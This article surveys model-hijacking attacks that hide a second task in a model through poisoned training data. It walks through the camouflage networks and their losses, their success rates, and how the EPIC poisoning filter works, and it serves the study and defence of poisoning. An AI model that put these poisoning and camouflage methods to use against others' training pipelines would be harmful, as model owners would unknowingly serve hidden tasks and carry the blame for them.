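# Filtering poisoned training data when the attack hides a second task in the model

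## Poisoned training data, hijacked models and filters

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. Someone who can slip examples into a training set can change how the finished model behaves without touching the training code or the model itself. Most poisoning attacks are meant to cause mistakes. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) proposed one with a different purpose, called model hijacking, in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*. A hijacked model still does the job its owner trained it for, the original task, but it also does a second job chosen by the attacker, the hijacking task. One defence against any kind of poisoning is to filter the training data by looking for suspicious examples and removing them.

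Such attacks are possible because training data is expensive to gather and label. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, note that many organisations cannot afford to produce their own and so take it from outside sources, which an attacker may have tampered with. One of their real-world examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements from them.

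### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, usually written θ. Training searches for parameters that give good predictions on a set of examples, each an input x with its label y.

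A loss function measures how bad a model's answer is. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. Suppose a model assigns a picture probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship". The loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the label is "cat", but −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if someone has labelled the picture "ship".

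The training loss L is the sum of the losses on all the examples, and training lowers it in small steps. In the notation of Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, one step is

θ(τ+1) = θ(τ) − η ∇L(θ(τ))

Here τ counts the steps, and ∇L is the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Since L is a sum over examples, its gradient is also a sum, with one term ∇Lᵢ for each example i. This term, called the per-example gradient, determines how example i contributes to the parameter update.

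The cat picture shows how much this pull depends on the label. The model computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is the probability minus one for the labelled class and the probability itself for the others. With the label "cat", the slopes are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a mild push towards "cat". With the label "ship", they are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, a strong push away from "cat" and towards "ship". The gradients differ even though the pixels are identical, so they reveal a change that a person looking through the images would miss without reading the labels.

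Features are the other quantity that filters examine. Cinà and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor and a classification layer. The extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the classification layer uses them to predict the class. Two photographs of horses can have similar features even if they share almost no pixels, because training pushes the network to treat them alike. Two images that look the same to a person can also have features that are far apart, and hijacking depends on this.

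### Four aims of poisoning

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to lower a model's accuracy in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a 2008 attack on spam filters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attackers sent spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, and a filter trained on it began to throw away legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen test input without reducing its general accuracy. In the version Yang and colleagues study, the attacker makes changes too slight to see to a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, and keeps their labels correct. A backdoor instead affects any input that contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them all the same label, so the model learns to answer with that label whenever the trigger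 appears.

Hijacking hides a second task in a model. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) made image classifiers rate written reviews. Their attack turns each review into an ordinary-looking image. The attacker also sets a label mapping in advance, which pairs each star rating with a class of the original task. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for instance, the digit 4 stood for five stars. If the model outputs "4" for a disguised review, the attacker reads it as five stars. Anyone else who submits a digit still gets the right digit back.

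NIST's taxonomy has classes for the first three aims and none for a hidden second task. Terms also vary between papers. Salem and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks on general accuracy, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) calls backdoors "targeted", a word that other authors keep for attacks on chosen inputs. Results for "targeted attacks" therefore need checking before they are applied to another kind of poisoning.

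Salem and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a special case of hijacking, in which the hijacking task's data are the inputs that carry the trigger and the task is to give one fixed answer. In hijacking more generally, the output can depend on what the disguised input contains. The hijacking task can have no more labels than the original task, because each of its labels needs an original label to stand for it. When Salem and colleagues tried to get round this limit by sorting hijacking labels into groups and querying the model twice, success fell below 30%.

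Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Osmosis Distillation* that their hijacking attack is not a backdoor, because it uses no trigger and does not aim to cause errors. This is compatible with the earlier argument, since backdoors may be only one kind of hijacking. A filter that caught every possible hijacking would also catch backdoors, but success against backdoors is little evidence that a filter will catch other hijackings. A backdoor filter can look for a pattern that recurs across the poisoned examples, or for a single class that has received all of them, and a hijacking attack need not produce either.

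### What the hijacker needs and what the owner loses

In Salem and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can add examples to the training set and later query the trained model, but doesn't need to know anything else about the model. Their experiments follow this assumption by using one public network, MobileNetV2, to prepare the poison and a different one, ResNet18, as the victim. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption, specifying that the attacker has no access to the architecture or the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). The attacker also needs container images, which are ordinary-looking pictures used to hide the hijacking examples.

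The attacker must disguise queries in the same way as the training examples. When Salem and colleagues sent undisguised handwritten digits to models hijacked for digit recognition, accuracy was around 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Hijacking also requires control of both, which is another similarity between the two attacks.

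Experiments on targeted poisoning and on model hijacking make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker. In targeted poisoning, Yang and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture, the training procedure and the defence, but allow poison in only 1% of the training examples. Hijackers know less and need far more poison. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 camouflaged samples to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for a poisoning rate of about 9%. Salem and colleagues found that 10,000 samples, or 17%, were enough to hide digit recognition in a CIFAR-10 model, and used 40,000 in their main experiments. This much poison gives a filter more poisoned examples to detect, but those examples can also resemble one another and no longer stand out as outliers.

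In Shi and colleagues' attack, every training example comes from the attacker, who publishes a small synthetic dataset advertised as a condensed version of a large one. The victim then adapts a ready-made model to this dataset. A filter therefore has no clean majority with which to compare suspicious examples.

Salem and colleagues name two harms. The first is that the owner gets blamed for a public model that now offers a service that may be illegal or unethical. Their hypothetical cases include a harmless image classifier that secretly identifies people in pornographic films, or sorts people by sexuality from their faces. The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs an application on the owner's machines without paying. Salem and colleagues quote prices showing that hosting a model with Google in Europe cost between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour, so the saving looks modest, at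 least for small models, and the attacker must first pay to train the network that makes the disguises. Zhang and colleagues call blame the main threat. They add that a hijacking task need not work well to do this damage, since one successful case might be enough to hold the owner accountable. If they are right, a filter that only weakens the second task does not remove the danger.

### Where a filter can act

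Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that dedicated defences against model hijacking were "currently absent". The filters researchers have tried against it were developed for other kinds of poisoning and act at one of three points.

Before training, a filter examines the dataset and removes samples that look suspicious. NIST explains that this approach relies on poisoned samples usually differing from samples that no attacker controls. An early method, Reject On Negative Impact, excludes an example if adding it to the training set lowers accuracy. This suits attacks on general accuracy but seems a poor fit for hijacking, which is designed to leave the original task intact. In Salem and colleagues' digit attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.5 percentage points with all 40,000 poisoned samples included. The poor fit is an inference from how the method works, because none of these studies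 tested it against hijacking.

A filter can also act during training. EPIC, a method from Yang and colleagues, repeatedly drops examples whose gradients have become isolated from those of their class. Repeated filtering may catch examples that look harmless at the start, because gradients depend on the model's current parameters.

After deployment, the owner has one last chance to filter, by screening queries. STRIP, a check against backdoors, heavily alters each input and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. A trigger tends to survive the changes and keep the prediction steady, so the probabilities stay concentrated on one class and the entropy is low. Shi and colleagues found that the entropy of their hijacking samples overlapped closely with that of clean ones. Salem and colleagues had found the same overlap using a simpler entropy threshold, which would have rejected many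 legitimate queries. Even a query filter that worked would leave the second task in the model, available again whenever someone ran the model without the filter.

### How to measure a hijacking and its defeat

Researchers evaluate a hijacked model by its utility and its attack success rate. Utility is the model's accuracy on clean test data from the original task. The closer it is to the accuracy of a model trained without poison, the less likely the owner is to notice the attack. The attack success rate is the model's accuracy on the hijacking task. To measure it, researchers disguise test examples from that task, submit them to the model, translate its answers back through the label mapping and count how many are right. A filter should lower the attack success rate without reducing utility.

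How far a filter can lower an attack's success rate depends on the kind of attack. In targeted poisoning, each trial either succeeds or fails, so the rate can fall to zero. Bullseye Polytope, one of the attacks that Yang and colleagues tested, made the model misclassify the chosen image in 86 of 100 trials without EPIC and in 1 of 100 with it. The success rate of another attack, Feature Collision, fell from 40% to 0%. Accuracy on a hijacking task doesn't fall to zero in the same way, because even guesses are sometimes right.

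| Aim of the poisoning | Measure of success | Score of a defeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy in general | Fall in accuracy on clean test data | No fall |
| Misclassify one chosen input | Share of attacks that cause the intended error | About 0% |
| Plant a backdoor | Share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label | Near 0%, apart from ordinary errors |
| Hide a second task | Accuracy on the hijacking task | Chance, about 20% for five equal classes |

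Zhang and colleagues' two text tasks, rating Yelp reviews and sorting Sogou news articles by subject, have five classes each. When they report that a defence reduced their attack to "almost random guesses", the expected accuracy is therefore about 20%, which is what the attacker would score by guessing without the model. The model's accuracy can be lower. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes, and only five of them stand for a star rating, so if its answers to disguised reviews are spread evenly over all ten, only 10% will be right.

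Unequal classes also make it harder to tell when an attack's success has fallen to chance. Salem and colleagues tried cleaning each query with a denoising network before it reached the hijacked model. The attack's success rate fell to 11.1% on digits, close to the 10% expected by chance. On a face-attribute task with eight classes it fell to 18.4%, which they also call almost random. Chance would be 12.5% if the classes were equal, but they are highly unequal, and a model that always predicted the most common class would exceed that without having learned anything. The denoising was impractical because it reduced accuracy on the original task by 37.2% in the digit attack and 41.6% in the face attack.

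A language model that Zhang and colleagues trained openly on the full set of Yelp reviews reached only about 69%, and their hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier reached 68%. The useful range for that task therefore runs from roughly 20%, the score from guessing, to 69%. A filter that cut the hijacked classifier from 68% to 44% would remove half of the attacker's gain over guessing, although the raw score would fall by only about a third.

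## How a second task is hidden in image training data

An attacker who wants a photo classifier to read handwritten digits could add handwritten digits to its training set. Salem and colleagues call this the naive attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with undisguised digits read 99.5% of new ones correctly. But anyone who looked through the training images would notice grey digits among the aeroplanes and frogs. Disguising the digits avoids this but usually lowers accuracy on the hijacking task, so Salem and colleagues treat the naive attack's score as an upper limit.

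### One digit from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognise a handwritten 7. The attacker first maps each digit to a CIFAR-10 class. Salem and colleagues pair classes by their position in each dataset's list, regardless of meaning, so 0 becomes "airplane", 1 becomes "automobile" and 7 becomes "horse". Any other pairing would work as long as the attacker uses it consistently.

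The attacker then picks a container image at random, such as a photograph of a truck. A specially trained network combines the 7 with the truck to produce a camouflaged sample, which looks like a slightly damaged photograph of the truck. The attacker labels it "horse" and adds it to the training set. When the owner trains the classifier, it learns the usual meaning of "horse" from photographs of real horses and a second meaning from thousands of camouflaged sevens.

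To use the finished model, the attacker takes a new handwritten 7, uses the same network to hide it in a container image, and submits that image to the model. The model outputs "horse", and the attacker looks this up in the label mapping to get 7.

A filter could look for wrong labels. The attacker pairs digits with containers at random, so only about one camouflaged sample in ten will have a label that matches its picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these mismatches could alert someone checking the data by hand. They suggest training an ordinary classifier and choosing containers from the photographs it gets wrong with the most confidence. People find these photographs hard to label too, so a wrong label looks less suspicious. However, the main experiments used random containers.

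Poison can also make up a large part of a class. When Salem and colleagues added 40,000 camouflaged digits to the CIFAR-10 training set, the "horse" class held about 5,000 horses and 4,000 disguised sevens. A filter may rely on the typical member of a class being clean, a condition that only narrowly holds here.

### The Camouflager

Salem and colleagues call their disguising network the Camouflager. It has two encoders, one for the hijacking image and one for the container image, and each compresses its input into a list of numbers. The Camouflager joins the two lists, and a decoder turns the result into a single image.

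Write h for the hijacking image, k for the container and s for the camouflaged sample. F stands for a ready-made feature extractor. In the basic version of the attack, called Chameleon, the Camouflager learns by minimising

L = ‖s − k‖ + ‖F(s) − F(h)‖

The bars denote the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The first term, the visual loss, compares pixels and is small when the sample looks like its container. The second term, the semantic loss, compares features and is small when the extractor produces nearly the same features for the sample as for the bare digit. Salem and colleagues took the features from the second-to-last layer of MobileNetV2. Neither term includes the victim's network, so the attacker does not need to know it.

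For the digit attack, the hiding network was trained on 10,000 digits and 1,000 container photographs. The pairs were shuffled on every pass so that the network would learn to hide any digit in any container. This stage needs no labels. The victim model later learns which class goes with which disguised digit from the labels in the poisoned training set.

The hijacked CIFAR-10 model classified 99% of disguised digits correctly, only half a point below the naive attack. Salem and colleagues also hid the digits in a model trained to sort celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset into eight classes, according to whether the person wore heavy make-up, had an open mouth and was smiling. The attack success rate was 99.5%, and accuracy on faces rose by 1.2 points, so an owner who checked only accuracy would have seen no sign of the attack. Salem and colleagues think the extra data had a regularising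 effect, keeping the model from fitting its training set too closely.

Chameleon performed worse when the two tasks used similar images. With the face task hidden in a CIFAR-10 model, it scored 65.7%, 14.3 points below the naive attack. Salem and colleagues say this is because faces contain more information than digits, and because CelebA images are more like CIFAR-10 images than digits are. The loss function helps explain why similarity matters. If a container's features are already close to those of the hijacking image, the semantic loss is low before the Camouflager changes anything, so that loss does little to push the sample's features away from the container's.

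Adverse Chameleon adds a third term, the adverse semantic loss, which rewards that movement:

L = ‖s − k‖ + ‖F(s) − F(h)‖ − ‖F(s) − F(k)‖

If a single feature has a value of 2 for the container and 5 for the hijacking image, a sample that keeps the container's value makes the two feature terms add up to 3 − 0 = 3. A sample with a value of 5 gives 0 − 3 = −3, and one with a value of 8 gives 3 − 6 = −3, so the feature terms do not penalise a sample for going past the hijacking image's value. Some Adverse Chameleon samples could therefore end up further from their containers, in the extractor's features, than undisguised hijacking images. That might make them easier for a filter to find, but this follows only from the formula, and Salem and colleagues did not measure it.

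The extra term raised the face task's score in a CIFAR-10 model from 65.7% to 73.7%, with utility 3.8 points below that of a clean model. Salem and colleagues give 73.7% for this case in their conclusion and in their tests of different settings, but one paragraph of their results gives it for the reverse case, in which CIFAR-10 is the hijacking task and CelebA the original one. That paragraph seems to swap the two cases' scores, because it compares 73.7% with a naive score of 80.0%, which is the face task's naive score implied by the earlier comparison (65.7 plus 14.3). If so, the reverse case scores 56.8%, although the introduction gives 58.6%, probably because of transposed digits.

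The attack also worked against two older image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG16, scoring above 99% on digits and above 70% on faces. The choice of feature extractor mattered more. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, a faster network, the scores in a CIFAR-10 model fell to 80.7% for digits and 60.5% for faces. The number of containers also mattered. The face task scored 44.7% with ten containers and 60.5% with 100. It did best with 1,000, then fell to 65.8% with 10,000.

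An attacker can also reuse a trained Camouflager. Salem and colleagues used the ones they had built for CIFAR-10 to hijack a classifier for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The hijacked classifier scored 99.5% on digits and 76.3% on faces.

### Hiding text in an image classifier

Zhang and colleagues hid texts in images using a network they call the Blender. One of the texts was a one-star review of a dentist. The label mapping paired one star with "airplane", so the camouflaged samples made from one-star reviews were labelled "airplane" in the CIFAR-10 training set, even when the container image showed a bird, a dog or a horse.

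The Blender starts with BERT, a language model that turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. A small network called the adapter rearranges these numbers into a grid that an image network can process. The rest resembles the Camouflager, with one encoder for the adapted text, another for the container image, and a decoder that produces the camouflaged sample. A version with a single encoder needs less computation and performed about as well in most tests.

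The semantic loss needs an extra step, because a review has no pixels and so no features in an image network. Zhang and colleagues added a linear layer that converts the adapter's output into a list of the same length as the features from VGG11, an image classifier. Write r for the review and T(r) for the converted list. The Blender minimises

L = ‖s − k‖² + ‖T(r) − F(s)‖²

where F now stands for VGG11. The first term again compares pixels, while the second makes VGG11's features for the finished picture match the converted text. The attacker needs VGG11 and the linear layer only while training the Blender and can then discard both.

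The adapter's output can serve as poison without the Blender, but it looks like random noise and can harm the original task. On STL-10, a set of photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images, it cut utility to 46% when the hidden task used Yelp reviews and 33% when it used Sogou news. With the Blender, utility was 93% and 92%.

For each original task, Zhang and colleagues set aside 100 images as containers and hid 5,000 texts in them, 1,000 for each of the five hijacking labels. In CIFAR-10, each affected class then had about five real photographs for every camouflaged sample. STL-10 has only 500 training images per class, so camouflaged samples outnumbered real photographs two to one in the five affected classes. A filter that keeps the majority of each class could therefore keep the camouflaged samples in those classes.

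Reusing containers leaves another clue. Each of the 100 containers holds 50 texts on average, so the training set contains many near-copies of the same picture, often under different labels. Chameleon has the same weakness because it hides 40,000 digits in 1,000 containers. A search for near-duplicates might expose both attacks, but neither Salem and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report trying one.

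The table gives the results without any defence. For the Camouflager, the reference score is the naive attack's score. For the Blender, it is the score of a language model trained openly on the full text dataset.

| Attack | Hijacking task | Original task | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate | Reference score | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Digits | CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 99% | 99.5% | −0.5 |
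| Chameleon | Digits | CelebA | 40,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | +1.2 |
| Adverse Chameleon | Face attributes | CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 73.7% | 80.0% | −3.8 |
| Adverse Chameleon | CIFAR-10 objects | CelebA | 40,000 | 56.8% | 86.8% | +3.8 |
| Blender | Yelp star ratings | MNIST, CIFAR-10 or STL-10 | 5,000 | 65–68% | 69% | Loss under 2 |
| Blender | Sogou news subjects | MNIST, CIFAR-10 or STL-10 | 5,000 | 94–95% | 95–96% | Loss under 2 |

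The Blender comes close to its reference scores with an eighth of the poison that Chameleon used, perhaps because BERT has already learned the hijacking task. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on that task, training it further to classify the reviews or articles, and then removed its last layer. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell sharply. But an attacker who has to run a fine-tuned BERT on every review could keep the last layer and get the star rating directly, so parasitic computing is a weak motive for this attack.

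Zhang and colleagues guessed that hijacking depends on spare capacity in the victim model. They tested this on a simple network that reached only 53% on its original task and presumably had little spare capacity. The attack still performed strongly, so choosing a smaller model may not protect an owner.

### What the stealth measurements cover

Salem and colleagues tested how well their camouflage worked by drawing 1,000 camouflaged samples, 1,000 undisguised digits and 1,000 original images at random. For each camouflaged sample or digit, they searched the original images in batches of 100 and measured the Euclidean distance to the closest one. With CIFAR-10 as the original task, the average distance was 0.51 for camouflaged samples and 0.93 for undisguised digits. They describe this as a reduction of about 82%, but it is about 45%, because 0.93 is 82% larger than 0.51. In the CelebA model,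 the distance fell from 1.2 to 0.77, or about 36%. They don't report the distance between original images, so it is hard to say whether a camouflaged sample at 0.51 would stand out.

They also mapped the data with t-SNE, a method that plots items on a plane, usually with similar ones close together. With 100 images of each kind, the camouflaged digits lay among the original photographs, while the bare digits formed a separate group. Such a map loses much of the detail in the data, so a filter that uses all of the features might still separate images that overlap on the plane.

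Salem and colleagues do not report using the victim model's inner layers for either measurement, so neither shows how far camouflaged samples lie from clean ones in the features that many filters examine. There are reasons to expect a gap. The semantic loss makes a disguised 7 resemble a 7 in MobileNetV2's features, where a real 7 is presumably far from a horse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Blender's small effect on utility to its samples having features distinct from those of the original images. If they are right, filters could use the same difference that protects the original task to detect the samples.

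However, the victim may not process the samples as MobileNetV2 does. The victim's accuracy on undisguised digits was no better than guessing, which suggests that what it learned from disguised digits does not transfer to them. Training also pushes the victim to give real horses and disguised sevens the same label, which could make their features similar in the later layers or leave them in two separate groups.

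Neither disguise is visually perfect. Salem and colleagues list unnatural-looking artefacts as a limitation of their attack, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the digits remain visible in the camouflaged CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues' own samples show some noise but no readable text, and training the Blender for longer, up to about 200 passes through the data, reduced the noise.

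### Hijacking an image generator

Chu, Liu and colleagues extended hijacking to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce new images like those in their training set, in *Neeko* (2025). Chameleon's method does not suit a GAN because it hides the second task in features that people can't see, but the attacker needs the GAN to produce a recognisable picture.

Neeko instead hides a small picture inside a large one, so that the small picture appears when someone shrinks the image. The simplest way to shrink an image from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32 is to keep one pixel from each block of 64. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the small image and can leave the rest of the large one almost unchanged. A network called the Disguiser learns to do this with two losses. One compares its full-size output with the original large picture, and the other compares the shrunken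 output with the small picture.

Chu and colleagues filled 30% of the training set with camouflaged images, and about 30% of the images the hijacked GAN then generated turned into hijacking images when shrunk. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. Hiding digits in a generator of celebrity faces raised the distance by 1.36, to 4.99.

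Neeko still puts poison in the training set, where a filter could find it. Chu and colleagues tried three standard clustering methods on 200 images, 30% of them camouflaged, and none isolated the poison. Their figures for one method are inconsistent, because they count 30 camouflaged images in one cluster and 70 in the other, when the test set should have held only 60. In the basic attack, shifting an image slightly can destroy the hidden picture. A sturdier version replaces ordinary shrinking with a trained decoder. It survived shifts and mirroring but reduced the quality of the ordinary output.

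### Hijacking that leaves the owner's data clean

Some attacks may involve no poisoned data for a filter to remove. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) hijacked models without any access to their training. The attacker needs at least one reference image for each class of the hijacking task, and access to the model's raw scores for its own classes or, with fuller access, its inner features. The attacker submits the reference images and records the results, then submits a new image and assigns it to the class whose reference gave the most similar result.

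In one test, Ghorbel and colleagues took models trained only to recognise emotions in faces and used them to tell apart 40 people who were not in the training data. Two of the four architectures ranked the right person first more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The matching takes place outside the model, so the hijacking task can have more classes than the original one. They suspect that large networks learn more than their task requires. For example, when the person in the query image wore glasses, most of the closest matches did too. Removing training examples would not address this. They propose compressing the model or training it to unlearn a particular second task.

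*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls the whole training process, either as a contractor that trains models for other companies or as someone who uploads finished models for others to download. The attacker can mix in hijacking data without disguising it as ordinary images, because the victim never sees the final training set. A company could therefore filter its own data perfectly and still get back a hijacked model. The attacker adds a noise pattern to each query and uses a private extra layer to convert the public model's scores into the classes of the hijacking task.

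He and colleagues report ratios instead of plain accuracy. They hijacked a classifier of handwritten digits to read photographed house numbers. It reached 94.67% of the accuracy of a model trained only for house numbers and kept 99.93% of its accuracy on handwriting. When the hijacking task was to recognize 43 kinds of traffic sign, the first ratio fell to 63.5%. This attack also requires the model to return its scores, so an owner could block this form of it by publishing only the predicted class.

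In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending in updates without sharing their data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who takes part in the training but sends only honest updates. The attacker uses a copy of the shared model to compute a "cloak" for each class in the hidden task, a pattern that makes the features of images from that class resemble those of a chosen class in the original task. To classify a new image, the attacker blends it with each cloak, submits all the versions and takes the most confident answer.

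Using nine of the ten digits, this attack scored 92.75% on a CIFAR-10 model, while attacks that poisoned the training scored only around 10%. The comparison puts poisoning at a disadvantage, because the poisoner acted at round 150 of 200 and honest updates then diluted the effect. A persistent poisoner might do better. Li and colleagues also plotted the shared model's own features, a comparison the Chameleon experiments lacked, and found that cloaked digits overlapped heavily with original images. Those digits appear only in queries, so a training filter cannot remove them.

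## How EPIC finds and drops isolated examples

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) to defend against targeted poisoning, reasoning from what the attacker has to achieve.

### Why a targeted poison might stand out

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a bird for a dog. The most direct method would be to add that photograph to the training data with the label "dog", because every training step on it would push the parameters towards the wrong answer. But the wrong label would be easy to notice. The attacker instead takes photographs of dogs, keeps their correct labels, and changes their pixels slightly so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction.

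Write x* for the bird photograph, y* for the label "dog", and x + δ for an altered dog photograph with its correct label y. The attack works if

∇L(x*, y*, θ) ≈ average of ∇L(x + δ, y, θ) over all the poisons

This has to hold for the parameters θ throughout training, not just for the final ones. The Gradient Matching attack increases the agreement directly, using a model trained on clean data to compute the gradients. Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack whose poisoned images don't visibly contain the trigger, uses the same technique. Bullseye Polytope instead places the poisons around the target in feature space, but Yang and colleagues argue that this also makes the gradients agree.

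In most of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Few photographs can imitate the target's gradient within that limit. Yang and colleagues searched combinations of 500 poisons for the smallest set that still made the attack succeed, and they call the members of this set effective poisons. The attack works without the other poisons, but removing only the effective ones makes it fail.

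When the model was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the 500 poisons, or roughly 40, were effective. In transfer learning, where the victim keeps a pretrained feature extractor and trains only the last layer, about 90% were effective. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gradient that a poison has to match, which covers every parameter in the network when training from scratch but only the last layer's far fewer parameters in transfer learning.

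They also argue that effective poisons end up with gradients unlike those of other examples. Each poison starts from a different dog photograph, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path, away from the other dogs but not close to the other poisons. The poisons can differ from one another because only their average gradient has to match the target's. If the target's gradient were (1, 0), two poisons with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) would match it perfectly on average while being at right angles to each other. In a model under attack by Gradient Matching, the effective poisons' gradients grew more similar to the target's as training went on. They became very different from one another within a few epochs (passes through the training data), before the model had learned the wrong answer.

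Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups within their class because small pixel changes can't move their gradients far. EPIC leaves many of them in the training set, which does no harm if they can't make the attack succeed.

The argument depends on the attacker having one target to imitate and a tight limit on pixel changes. A hijacker has to teach the model thousands of inputs and can choose their labels freely, so the argument gives no reason to expect camouflaged samples to be isolated.

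### Why high loss and low confidence are poor guides

A simpler filter would drop the examples with the highest loss, or those whose labels the model gives the lowest probability. Yang and colleagues tried both filters with several thresholds, and both had to drop far more clean data than EPIC did to remove the effective poisons. In their conference slides, they add that the filters dropped clean examples at about the same rate as effective poisons, which is no better than dropping examples at random. Effective poisons could be among the dogs, among the birds or between the two, depending on the stage of training, so they were not reliably at the edge of a class.

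A gradient also contains information that the loss leaves out. Take two pictures labelled "dog", to which a model with three classes gives the following probabilities:

| Picture | Dog | Cat | Truck | Loss | Slopes of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | (−0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.51 | (−0.4, 0, 0.4) |

Two examples can have the same loss and confidence but different gradients. If the model partly mistakes many dogs for cats and only one dog for a truck, the dog mistaken for a truck is isolated in gradient space even though its loss is ordinary.

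### The algorithm

EPIC first trains the model on the full dataset for K epochs as a warm-up, because an untrained network's gradients are a poor guide to which examples belong together, and the effective poisons need a few epochs to separate from their class.

For each example, EPIC then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, because comparing full gradients would be slow. This gradient takes only slightly more computation than the loss itself, and Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that it accounts for most of the variation in the size of the full gradient.

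With cross-entropy loss, this stand-in depends only on the example's label and the model's predicted probabilities. It is either the list of slopes in the table above or that list multiplied by the last layer's weights, which are the same for every example. Two examples labelled "dog" with the same probabilities therefore have the same stand-in, however different their features are. As the model learns an example, the probability of its label approaches 1 and the slopes shrink towards zero, so the stand-ins for all the well-learned members of a class gather near one point. A poison can only be isolated while the probability of its label is still clearly below 1, so EPIC could fail to drop samples that the model learns easily, as it may with thousands of disguised digits.

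Next, EPIC picks a fixed number of medoids in each class. A medoid is an actual example that represents the examples closest to it. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the gradients of examples i and j. The ideal set of medoids S would minimise

Σᵢ min d(i, j), with the minimum taken over the medoids j in S

This is the total distance from each example to its nearest medoid. No known method finds the best set quickly in every case, so EPIC restates the problem as maximising a score, known as a facility-location objective:

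U(S) = Σᵢ max [c − d(i, j)], with the maximum taken over the medoids j in S

The constant c is at least the largest distance, so no term is negative. A greedy search starts with no medoids and repeatedly adds the example that raises the score most. Adding a medoid never lowers the score, and it helps less when there are already many. For scores with these two properties, the greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

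Finally, EPIC assigns every example to the nearest medoid in its class and counts the examples assigned to each medoid. If a medoid is the only example assigned to it, EPIC treats it as isolated and permanently removes it. The model trains on the remaining data for T epochs, and then EPIC computes new gradients and repeats the process.

### A small example

Imagine a class of ten training examples with two-dimensional gradients, from which EPIC picks three medoids. The numbers are invented.

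| Examples | Gradients |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2), (0, −2) |
| 6 to 9 | (6, 0), (6, 1), (6, −1), (7, 0) |
| 10 | (−8, 0) |

The largest distance is 15, between examples 9 and 10, so c can be 15. In the first round, the greedy search tries each example as the only medoid. Example 1 gives the smallest total distance, 39.2, compared with 40.5 for examples 2 and 3. Later rounds keep example 1 and add more medoids.

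| Round | New medoid | Total distance to nearest medoid | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Example 1 | 39.2 | 110.8 |
| 2 | Example 6 | 17.0 | 133.0 |
| 3 | Example 10 | 9.0 | 141.0 |

EPIC picks example 10 in the third round because it is 8 away from its nearest medoid, and making it a medoid removes all of that distance. Any other choice would remove at most 2. Isolated examples get picked because they are far from everything else.

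Example 1 now represents five examples, including itself, and example 6 represents four. Example 10 represents only itself, so EPIC drops it. EPIC would do this whether example 10 was a poison or an unusual but genuine photograph.

If we add an eleventh example at (−8, 1), right beside example 10, the greedy search still picks examples 1 and 6 first, and then one of the two outlying examples. Whichever it picks also represents the other, so its count is two and EPIC keeps both. Poisons can therefore survive in very small groups, as long as there are too few medoids to split them up.

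### Settings and running time

The number of medoids controls how strict the filter is. Yang and colleagues tested EPIC-0.1, EPIC-0.2 and EPIC-0.3, which pick 10%, 20% and 30% of the data as medoids. For a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, 10% is 500 medoids. More medoids divide the class into smaller groups and isolate more examples, including clean ones. If every example were a medoid, EPIC would drop the whole class.

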